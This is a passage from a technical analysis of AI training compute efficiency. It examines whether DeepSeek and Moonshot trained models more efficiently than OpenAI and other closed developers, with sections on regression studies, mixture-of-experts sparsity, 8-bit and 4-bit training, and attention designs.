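| 2-fold | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 6-fold | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 20-fold | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 2.9 | 1.6 |

None of these rates brings either ratio down to 1, but errors in the compute estimates could easily do so. Release dates also show only roughly when a developer settled on its methods, and a delay of a few months matters a lot when the models were released only three months apart.

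Release dates explain little of the largest ratios. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 came out less than a month apart, so correcting for progress at 6-fold a year lowers the ratio only from 115 to about 100. For Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months apart, it falls from 119 to a little under 60. DeepSeek released R1 before Grok 3 became available to developers, so the correction raises the ratio for that pair. The longest gap is 15 months, between GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. Progress over that period should have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 9, but Alibaba used only 7 times less, so after the correction it looks slightly less efficient than OpenAI had been.

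The correction is partly circular. Every Llama model is open-weight, so the slope behind the 6-fold figure comes entirely from open models. Analysts also know training compute mainly for open-weight models, so those models heavily influence the trend in b. If DeepSeek and Alibaba improved faster than closed developers, their progress would have raised the annual rate, and correcting with that rate would remove some of the advantage we are trying to measure. The problem is worse for MIRI's higher figures, because they are based on the models that reached each level with the least training compute, and many of those are open-weight.

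Epoch AI argues that fast progress makes it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek trained on other models' outputs. The release dates can account for only part of the difference in training compute. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek released R1. Even if training efficiency improved 10-fold a year, four months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a little over 2, whereas o1 probably took 6 to 10 times as much compute as R1.

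### Developers with better methods may choose to use less compute

Regressions on date and compute usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and others, made this assumption, which Ho has since called "clearly false". Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how the assumption could distort the results.

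The problem arises because developers choose how much compute to use after they have seen how well their methods work. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute and data, their models will score highly for both reasons, but the regression will attribute the whole difference to scale. It will overestimate the effect of scale and underestimate progress over time. If companies with better methods use less compute because they can compete with less, both errors are reversed.

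Whitfill does not settle which case is more common, but gives a hypothetical example of the second, in which Anthropic has better methods than xAI and so has no reason to train on as much data. Something similar happened in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost three points higher than Grok 3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about a tenth of the compute. If such cases are common, the usual annual rates are too high, and the date correction reduces the compute ratios too much.

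Whitfill estimated the size of the bias using simulated data in which methods improved by 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

In controlled experiments, where researchers change the amount of data and keep the method fixed, the exponent that relates prediction error to the amount of data is about 0.37. The earlier paper by Ho and others estimated 0.04. Whitfill calculates that the paper could therefore have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If the growth rate were nine times slower, a 3-fold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

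Ho and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring k within model families, where methods barely change. But their trend in b still combines data from different developers. A regression can account for lasting differences between developers by estimating a separate effect for each one.

### The MIT regression

Mertens and colleagues at MIT ran a regression on 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. The study tries to separate the effects of raw compute, progress shared across the field and advantages specific to a company, according to *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study.

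Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. The researchers added closed models from other sources and collected training token counts by hand. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and the researchers gave each one its base model's token count. They found counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 models on the leaderboard. The data therefore contain much less independent information about training compute than 809 separately trained models would.

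They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after subtracting what a model would get by guessing. They then converted the scores to log-odds, also called logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 73 per cent becomes about 1 and 88 per cent becomes about 2. The conversion makes the S-shaped relationship between scores and compute roughly straight. The regression is

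logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The slope of 0.789 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Each period effect covers all models from one of three spans of time, and each developer effect covers all of one company's models. Compute, date and developer together account for 53 per cent of the variance in log-odds, and the model effect covers the rest, which is differences between individual models.

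An effect in log-odds is hard to interpret, but we can convert it into a compute multiplier. If a developer has an effect d, we want the factor M by which another developer with no such advantage would have to increase its compute c to get the same score:

0.789 × log₁₀(c) + d = 0.789 × log₁₀(M × c)

The right-hand side equals 0.789 × log₁₀(M) + 0.789 × log₁₀(c). Subtracting the term in c from both sides leaves d = 0.789 × log₁₀(M), and therefore

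M = 10^(d / 0.789)

The same conversion works for the period effects. Models from July 2024 to March 2025 have an effect of 0.692 relative to models from October 2022 to September 2023, which converts to a 7.5-fold (10^0.877) gain in compute efficiency shared by all developers. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is about 3.5-fold a year, a little over half the rate that Ho and colleagues found.

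The shared gain depends on which models the regression includes. Among 122 models from major developers, it is only 2.2-fold over the same period, but among the 61 of those with above-median compute, it is 51-fold. The difference might mean recent methods save more compute at larger scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, but Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope had changed over time and found no statistically significant change.

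### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences among the highest-scoring models to compute. Their main example compares Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of their data, with GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and OpenAI's developer effect added 0.3 relative to Meta's. Differences specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

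The comparison relies on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is probably about ten times too high. With Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e26 FLOP and the same slope, compute would add 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the unexplained loss would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.5. Compute would still contribute the most by a wide margin.

Better methods matter much more for modest scores. The compute needed to reach some lower thresholds fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period, which Mertens and colleagues credit to shared progress, company-specific techniques and innovations in individual models. They also found that two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. This is comparable to the gap between the most and least efficient major developers, so a single pair of models is weak evidence about the companies that trained them.

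### DeepSeek in the MIT estimates

The table converts the study's developer effects into compute multipliers relative to a group of smaller developers. The approximate 95 per cent ranges use the published standard errors but leave out uncertainty in the slope, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Compute multiplier | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 62 | 41 to 92 |
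| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 390 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

DeepSeek has the lowest efficiency estimate, and its range includes 1, so the regression can't clearly distinguish it from the smaller developers. The estimates for the closed developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are four to six times higher. Restricting the sample to major developers narrows the gap to less than a factor of 2, but DeepSeek still ranks below all three.

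They are also poor evidence that it was less efficient, because the ranges for the three closed companies span a factor of 2,000 or more. The study has few closed models, and they used far more compute than the smaller developers' baseline models. To estimate how well a small developer would have done with OpenAI's compute, the regression has to extend its fitted line across several powers of ten, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the developer effect.

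### The study counts parameters that DeepSeek-V3 doesn't use

The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8, or about 6e25 FLOP. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion total parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Applying the 6ND rule to all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0e25 FLOP, which matches the study's figure. Applying it to only the active parameters gives 3.3e24 FLOP. The study therefore appears to overstate the model's compute about 18-fold and to understate its efficiency by the same factor.

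Meta's Llama models up to March 2025 used all their parameters for every token, so the same method gives the right figure for them. The mistake therefore lowers DeepSeek's position relative to Meta's. Correcting it for V3 alone would raise DeepSeek's multiplier by less than 18-fold, because the developer effect averages over all the company's models in the data. The increase could still be large if several of those models are mixture-of-experts.

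The error also weakens one of the study's robustness checks. To test whether the results depend on guesses about closed models, Mertens and colleagues removed 16 closed models and repeated the analysis. DeepSeek-V3 then replaces GPT-4.5 as the top model, and compute still seems to explain most of the progress since Llama 2 70B, adding 1.5 in log-odds. If compute is calculated from active parameters, however, V3 used about 4 times as much as Llama 2 70B, not 80 times. Compute would then account for about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between Llama 2 70B's score of 30.2 per cent and V3's 73.2 per cent. On the corrected count, most of the improvement in the best open-weight model came from something other than training compute.

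Closed models may have the same problem, because the study's source for their sizes, LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, gives total parameters for mixture-of-experts models. It lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. At that size, the study's compute figure implies about 120 trillion training tokens, eight times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Some of the listed sizes are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 appears at 300 billion parameters and GPT-5.1, released three months later, at 2 trillion. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models use only some of their parameters for each token, the study understates their efficiency too, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate.

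### Why the averages and the matched pairs disagree

The miscount only partly explains why DeepSeek looks ordinary in the regression and very efficient in the matched pairs. The two approaches also cover different models. The study ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, because its data don't include the compute they use while reasoning. That excludes both versions of R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, four of the five DeepSeek and Moonshot models in the pairs. The fifth, DeepSeek's update to V3, came out just as the leaderboard was closing. The regression therefore can't capture the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training.

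A developer effect also gives weight to models too old or too small to compare with GPT-5. Microsoft's multiplier of about 60 depends heavily on such models. Microsoft appears 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but only 1.3 times as efficient among major developers' models with above-median compute, even though DeepSeek's compute is overstated, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient. Microsoft also trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the compute count omits the training of those larger models.

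Comparing two individual models from the study's data gives a different result from the developer averages. GPT-4.5 and the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 came out about two months apart, and neither is a reasoning model. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used 63 times as much compute and scored 84.6 per cent against 73.2. At a slope of 0.789, that difference in scores corresponds to a factor of about 8 in compute, which leaves a factor of about 8 in DeepSeek's favour. Using active parameters for V3 and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 raises DeepSeek's advantage to about 15, compared with about 40 for the same two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

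This result is sensitive to the slope. Among major developers' models with above-median compute, Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.467, which means each additional point of score requires more compute. The gap between the two scores would then correspond to about a 31-fold difference in compute, and DeepSeek's advantage would fall from a factor of 15 to about 4.

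## What mixture-of-experts models save

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Researchers can measure how much compute this design saves by training small models that differ in little else, so the evidence is better than for most methods that differ between developers.

### How a router sends a token to a few experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each of 60 layers. *Kimi K2* describes a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek gives the full procedure:

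1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers (7,168 of them in K2). The router compares this list with a stored list for each expert, which gives one score per expert.
2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert processes the token.
4. The layer adds up the eight outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

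The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so the selection starts afresh.

A parameter costs FLOP only when the model multiplies it by something, and the experts that the router passes over do no multiplication. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, approximates the active count as

active parameters ≈ parameters every token uses + (experts selected / experts available) × parameters in all the routed experts

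Each K2 expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The 384 experts in each of 60 layers total 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, or 21 billion parameters. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token uses add about 11 billion, for a total of 32.6 billion. The router, which selects the experts, adds less than 3 million parameters per layer, so the selection takes almost no compute.

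The parameters that one token leaves unused still add capability because other tokens use them. A dense model uses the same weights for legal English, Python and organic chemistry. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so different experts can learn different things, and the whole model can store more without doing more arithmetic per token. Small experts help because the router can combine them in more ways. In Mixtral, an early open-weight mixture-of-experts model, the router selects 2 of 8 large experts, which allows 28 combinations in each layer. Selecting 8 of 384 allows about 10^16. The shared expert holds what nearly every token needs, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

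DeepSeek's 2026 models offer some evidence of what the extra parameters contribute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) does worse than V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) on knowledge tests because of its size, but gets comparable results on reasoning if it can reason for longer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total parameters, since V4-Flash also has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters.

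### Comparing models of equal size exaggerates the saving

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. The 6ND rule gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7e24 FLOP

A dense model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP

or 33 times as much. But DeepSeek didn't save a factor of 33, because the dense model would have been better. It would have applied all 1.6 trillion parameters to every token. The useful question is how much compute a dense model needs to reach the same prediction error, and that dense model is a good deal smaller.

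*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. The two finished within about 0.01 of each other in prediction error. At equal error, the mixture-of-experts design saved about 7-fold in training compute, rather than the 20-fold that a comparison by total size would suggest.

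The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, averaged 45.5 across benchmarks and the dense model averaged 44.0, but their scores differed more on individual tests. Ling-mini-beta scored 16 points higher on HumanEval-Plus, a coding test, and 12 points lower on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. Two models with equal prediction error can therefore have different strengths, and a compute multiplier measured on one benchmark might be well above or below 7.

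### The saving at each level of sparsity

The matched pair was the last step of a larger study, in which Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models. In the main experiment, they varied the pool from 2 experts to 256 while fixing the number and size of the selected experts to hold compute per token constant. They repeated this at budgets from 1e18 to 3e20 FLOP, tuning learning rates and batch sizes for each budget. Prediction error fell every time they enlarged the pool, including the increase to the largest size, at which only 0.8 per cent of the experts were active.

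They then fitted a formula for what they call efficiency leverage, which is the compute multiplier with a dense model as the baseline. For experts of a given size, it simplifies to

multiplier = (A + 0.016)^(−p)

where A is the share of experts that each token uses. The exponent p is about 0.65 at 1e22 FLOP for experts of nearly the best size, and it rises by 0.076 with each tenfold increase in compute. The table gives the multipliers that follow from the fitted values at 1e22 FLOP.

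| Share of experts used | Multiplier over a dense model | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3.6 | |
| 6.2% | 5.2 | 1.46 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 | 1.39 |
| 1.6% | 9.4 | 1.29 |
| 0.8% | 11.2 | 1.20 |

Halving the share always helps, but by less each time. The constant 0.016 in the formula limits the multiplier at this budget to about 14, however many experts the developer adds.

The rise in p with compute matters a lot for frontier models, but it is the least certain part of the formula. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5 per cent of its experts, counting the shared one. The formula gives it a multiplier of about 7 at 1e22 FLOP and about 12 at the 3.3e24 FLOP that DeepSeek used. The second figure relies on a trend fitted to runs at least 10,000 times smaller. Ling-mini-beta supports the formula only up to roughly 5e21 FLOP.

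For K2, Moonshot compared models with different-sized pools of experts at a validation loss of 1.5, but did not compare them with a dense model. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the number of experts available divided by the number selected. The table compares Moonshot's results with what the Ling team's formula predicts for the same designs at 1e21 FLOP, near the top of the range Moonshot tested.

| Comparison | Moonshot's measured saving | Ling formula |
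|---|---|---|
| Sparsity 48 against 8 | 1.69 | 2.2 |
| Sparsity 48 against 16 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Sparsity 48 against 32 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

The two companies' results agree closely for very sparse models and less well for the step up from sparsity 8. They used different data and possibly different optimisers, so a gap of that size isn't surprising. In Moonshot's results, doubling the pool of experts cut the compute needed by about 18 per cent from sparsity 8 to 16 and 17 per cent from 16 to 32, and the savings didn't slow from 32 to 48. However, each doubling adds more parameters than the last. Going from 64 to 128 experts in a model like K2 adds about 170 billion parameters, and going from 192 to 384 adds about 500 billion.

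Earlier studies disagreed about whether the saving persists as models grow. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it shrinks and eventually disappears. Tian and colleagues think they found this because they trained every model on the same amount of text. By Tian and colleagues' estimates, at 1e22 FLOP the best sparse model uses a little over half as much compute per token as the best dense one and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. A fixed dataset would therefore leave the sparse models undertrained. Ludziejewski and colleagues, by contrast, reported savings of more than tenfold in 2024. Tian and colleagues attribute part of that to a sparser design and part to using the same training settings at every scale.

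The larger tests from 2026 don't isolate the effect of sparsity. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites an April 2026 experiment at 1e22 FLOP on a model with 32 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, but it tested a way of spreading tokens over the experts. Moonshot measured a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3 over K2 at equal loss, but the gain also reflects changes to attention, data and training methods. A multiplier of about 7 is well supported at 1e22 FLOP. A larger one is plausible with more compute, but it rests on extrapolation.

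### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

Open-weight developers have more than quadrupled the total size of their largest models since 2024.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 2.2e11 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0e11 |
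| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 2.9e11 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 6.3e11 |

The big increase in sparsity came with K2. Moonshot used 384 experts, up from 256 in DeepSeek's V3, and halved the number of attention heads, so K2 has 54 per cent more parameters than V3 but uses slightly less compute per token. Since then the active share of parameters has stopped falling, and newer models have grown mainly by adding both total and active parameters.

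The sparsity of a model's experts is an incomplete guide to the sparsity of the whole model. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, a sparsity of 56 against K2's 48, but it uses a larger share of its parameters for each token than K2 does. The dimensions in the Kimi K3 model card explain why. K3's experts work on a compressed version of the token with 3,584 numbers, half the full width, so each has only 33 million parameters. Across all layers, the selected experts total about 49 billion parameters, less than half of the 104 billion active ones. In K2, they made up about 65 per cent. The rest of K3's active parameters belong to attention, two full-width shared experts per layer and other parts that every token uses.

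Some recent models have done well with less extreme sparsity. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion (6 per cent) are active. It reports that the model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks, but is weaker at expert-level science. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has fewer total and active parameters than V3, and its training took about 2.5e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, against 3.3e24 for V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on most benchmarks. V4-Flash's active share of 4.6 per cent is close to V3's 5.5, so greater sparsity can explain little of that improvement.

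### Keeping all the experts in use

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on improves faster, so the router scores it higher on the next batch, while the experts that receive few tokens learn almost nothing. The model then needs as much memory as a large model but is only as capable as a small one. Imbalance also slows training, because developers spread the experts over many chips and every chip has to wait for the busiest one.

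The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use of experts to the error that training minimises, but DeepSeek notes that too large a penalty harms the model. For V3, the company mainly used a bias for each expert, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised the bias of underloaded ones by a fixed amount. The bias affects only which experts the router selects. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, so balancing interferes less with what the model learns. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

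The fixed step becomes a problem with hundreds of experts. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an independent analysis of Moonshot's technical report, explains that the bias changes by the same amount whether an expert has 1 per cent too many tokens or ten times too many, so it either overshoots or takes too long to reach the right value. K3 instead calculates the correction directly, using a method called Quantile Balancing. In a batch of 56,000 tokens, with 16 of 896 experts selected for each, every expert's fair share is 1,000 tokens. For each token, the method calculates how far an expert's score is above or below the cutoff for selection. It then ranks these margins across the batch and sets the expert's bias so that exactly 1,000 of them end up above zero. The new bias applies from the next training step.

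Even this balances the load only approximately, since it uses the previous batch to predict the next. Moonshot therefore also copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips during each step, so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot proved a small number of spare copies is enough for any pattern of demand.

Very sparse models also need a way to keep their internal values from growing out of control. K3 compresses each token, passes it through an expert and expands it again, which takes about four matrix multiplications in a row that would otherwise have nothing to limit the size of their outputs. Moonshot therefore rescales the combined output of the experts before expanding it, and uses an activation function whose output can't exceed 100. Moonshot's launch post (Kimi, 2026) describes routing and optimisation at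 this sparsity as "first-order challenges". These methods let a model with hundreds of experts per layer achieve the savings measured in small experiments, though they don't lower the FLOP count much themselves.

### The costs that FLOP leave out

If training FLOP were the only concern, developers would use far more experts than they do. The Ling team got its best results with 0.8 per cent of experts active, while the largest open models use 2 to 4 per cent. Moonshot tested a sparsity of 64 for K2 but settled on 48, because the higher sparsity would have made the model more complex to run.

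The most obvious drawback is memory. The chips must hold all the parameters because the router may select any expert. Ling-mini-beta needed a seventh of the dense model's compute but nearly three times its memory. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when stored as 4-bit numbers, and Kimi recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators. *LatentMoE* (2026), which introduced compressing tokens before they reach the experts, treats both memory and computation as limits on practical deployment.

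The second drawback is communication between chips. When a token's experts sit on different chips, in every layer the system has to send the token to each of them and collect the results. In K2, this takes up to 8 copies of 7,168 numbers, or 57,344 numbers in total, per layer in each direction. K3 selects twice as many experts but sends half as many numbers to each, so its maximum is the same. In V3, DeepSeek limited how many machines one token's experts could be on. It removed that limit in V4, after redesigning how the system divides up the work.

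While chips wait for data, their utilisation falls. DeepSeek reports that V3 needed 180,000 H800 chip-hours for each trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is

6 × 37 billion × 1 trillion / (180,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip

which is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use, utilisation was only about 23 per cent. If a dense model would have reached 40 per cent, a 7-fold saving in FLOP would have been a 4-fold saving in chip-hours. Not all of the shortfall comes from the experts, since 8-bit training has overheads of its own and the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek says it hid nearly all the communication behind computation. Still, a comparison in FLOP probably makes sparse models look better than a comparison in dollars would.

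### Do closed developers use the same design?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is known to be dense, took 11.5 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but scored 4 points lower than V3's first version on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With each point equivalent to a quarter more compute, V3's training was about 28 times as efficient. If sparsity made V3 7 to 12 times as efficient, it accounts for most of that difference, and better data, five months of general progress and everything else account for the remaining factor of 2 to 4. This split is rough because the sparsity estimate is based on prediction error, while the total is based on benchmark scores.

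The same explanation works for closed models only if they are dense, and the little that their developers have disclosed suggests that at least some are not. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b selects 4 of 128 experts per token, as Li notes, which gives it a sparsity of 32, the same as DeepSeek-V3's. OpenAI therefore had a very sparse design working by August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't have used one in that model. Google's GShard, one of the systems that made mixture-of-experts models practical, had more than 600 billion parameters and ran on 2,048 of Google's own chips several years before DeepSeek-V3. Google has also said that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model from 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and Anthropic has not published that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

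Sparsity could explain all or very little of the smaller compute ratios, depending on the closed models' architectures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 8 times the compute of the DeepSeek-R1 version that matched its score, and GPT-5 about 11 times that of Kimi K2.5. If both closed models were dense, that alone would be enough to produce ratios of that size. If they were sparse but used one expert in eight, the open models' greater sparsity would account for a factor of only about 1.7 by Moonshot's measurements, or 2 by the Ling team's formula. If they were as sparse as gpt-oss-120b, sparsity would account for almost none of the difference, and the ratios would have to come from other methods, the data or errors in the compute estimates.

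## What low precision, new attention designs and optimisers save

Besides sparsity, Chinese developers have published several techniques that could account for part of the difference in training compute. Some reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given result, which raises capability per FLOP. Others let a chip perform the same operations faster or more cheaply, which reduces the cost of training but leaves capability per FLOP unchanged. Low precision, which helped make DeepSeek-V3 cheap to train, belongs to the second group.

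### Numbers in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Chips store numbers in a form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits set how finely the format can distinguish numbers of similar size.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4e38 | 0.4% |
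| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The rounding errors given here don't cover numbers close to zero, where the errors are larger. Ignoring the sign, the 4-bit format can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move between chips faster, and most chips can multiply them faster, but the FLOP count stays the same.

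### How DeepSeek trained V3 in 8 bits

The 8-bit format can't hold a number above 448, so the system divides a table of numbers by a scale that brings the largest one within the limit, and reverses the division after multiplying. If one value is a million times the typical value, the division shrinks the typical value to about 0.0004, which the format rounds to zero because the smallest positive number it can hold is about 0.002. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's representation and for every 128 × 128 block of weights, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

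Errors also build up when the chip adds numbers. Each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it multiplies 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore added the subtotal to a 32-bit running total after every 128 products.

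The company kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, the routers and the output layer, in 16 or 32 bits. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of every weight. A single training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit numbers, so without the master copy most updates would be lost to rounding.

DeepSeek measured the loss of accuracy by training two smaller mixture-of-experts models twice each, once mostly in 8 bits and once in 16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. The 8-bit runs ended with a prediction error within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit runs, a difference DeepSeek considered normal variation between runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so making up for a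 0.25 per cent increase would take about 5 per cent more compute (1.0025^20).

If anything, then, 8-bit training slightly lowers capability per FLOP. In exchange, DeepSeek could use the H800's faster 8-bit arithmetic.

According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot stored some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory, but calculated in 16 bits because early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic could hurt performance. K2 still scored 3.4 points higher than the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and used slightly less compute.

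### Four-bit weights come in after pre-training

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both use 4-bit weights, but their developers introduced them during post-training, through quantisation-aware training. In this method, the model makes predictions with weights rounded to 4 bits, while training updates a precise copy of each weight. Over many steps, the weights move to values that still work well after rounding, so the developer can then release only the 4-bit version.

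Kimi states that K3 used this method from supervised fine-tuning onwards, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate numbers that pass between layers). DeepSeek applied the method to the experts' weights and to part of the attention mechanism. K3's format gives each group of 32 weights its own scale. The groups have to be small because any weight less than 1/24 the size of the largest in its group rounds to zero.

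4-bit weights mainly save memory when the model runs. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory be a third more efficient. K3 keeps only its experts' weights in low precision. Applied Compute, an AI company that has trained K3 further, calculates that these weights make up 47 per cent of the parameters used for each token. They also make up nearly all of K3's total parameters, so 4-bit storage shrinks almost the whole model but affects less than half of the arithmetic.

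Full pre-training in 4 bits would be a much bigger change, because rounding errors would affect every step of the main run. Neither DeepSeek's nor Moonshot's use of 4-bit weights is evidence that 4-bit pre-training works at this scale.

### Attention designs save most on long texts

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one and combines information from those that match best. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The model has to store two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key for the comparison and a value that holds the information to pass on.

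Latent attention, which DeepSeek used in V3 and Moonshot in K2, compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list. K3's version stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that uncompressed keys and values would need about 42 times as many. But the heads still compare each token with every earlier one, so latent attention mainly saves memory rather than FLOP.

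Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. A small indexer rates the earlier tokens, and the attention heads use only those with the highest ratings. Moonshot adopted sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, a November 2026 update to K3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the layers with sparse attention use at most 2,048 earlier tokens, however long the text is. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2 per cent, although the indexer still has to rate the rest.

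Linear attention replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size. In Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, each head has a table of 128 × 128 numbers and updates it for every token:

1. It reduces the numbers already in the table, at a separate rate for each row, so that old information fades.
2. It looks up what the table returns for the new token's key and removes some or all of it, so that old and new information don't mix.
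3. It writes the new token's value into the table.
4. It reads from the table to produce the head's output.

These steps take the same work for the millionth token as for the tenth. But a table of 16,384 numbers can't preserve every detail of a long text. K3 therefore uses linear attention in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 keep latent attention, which can look up any earlier token.

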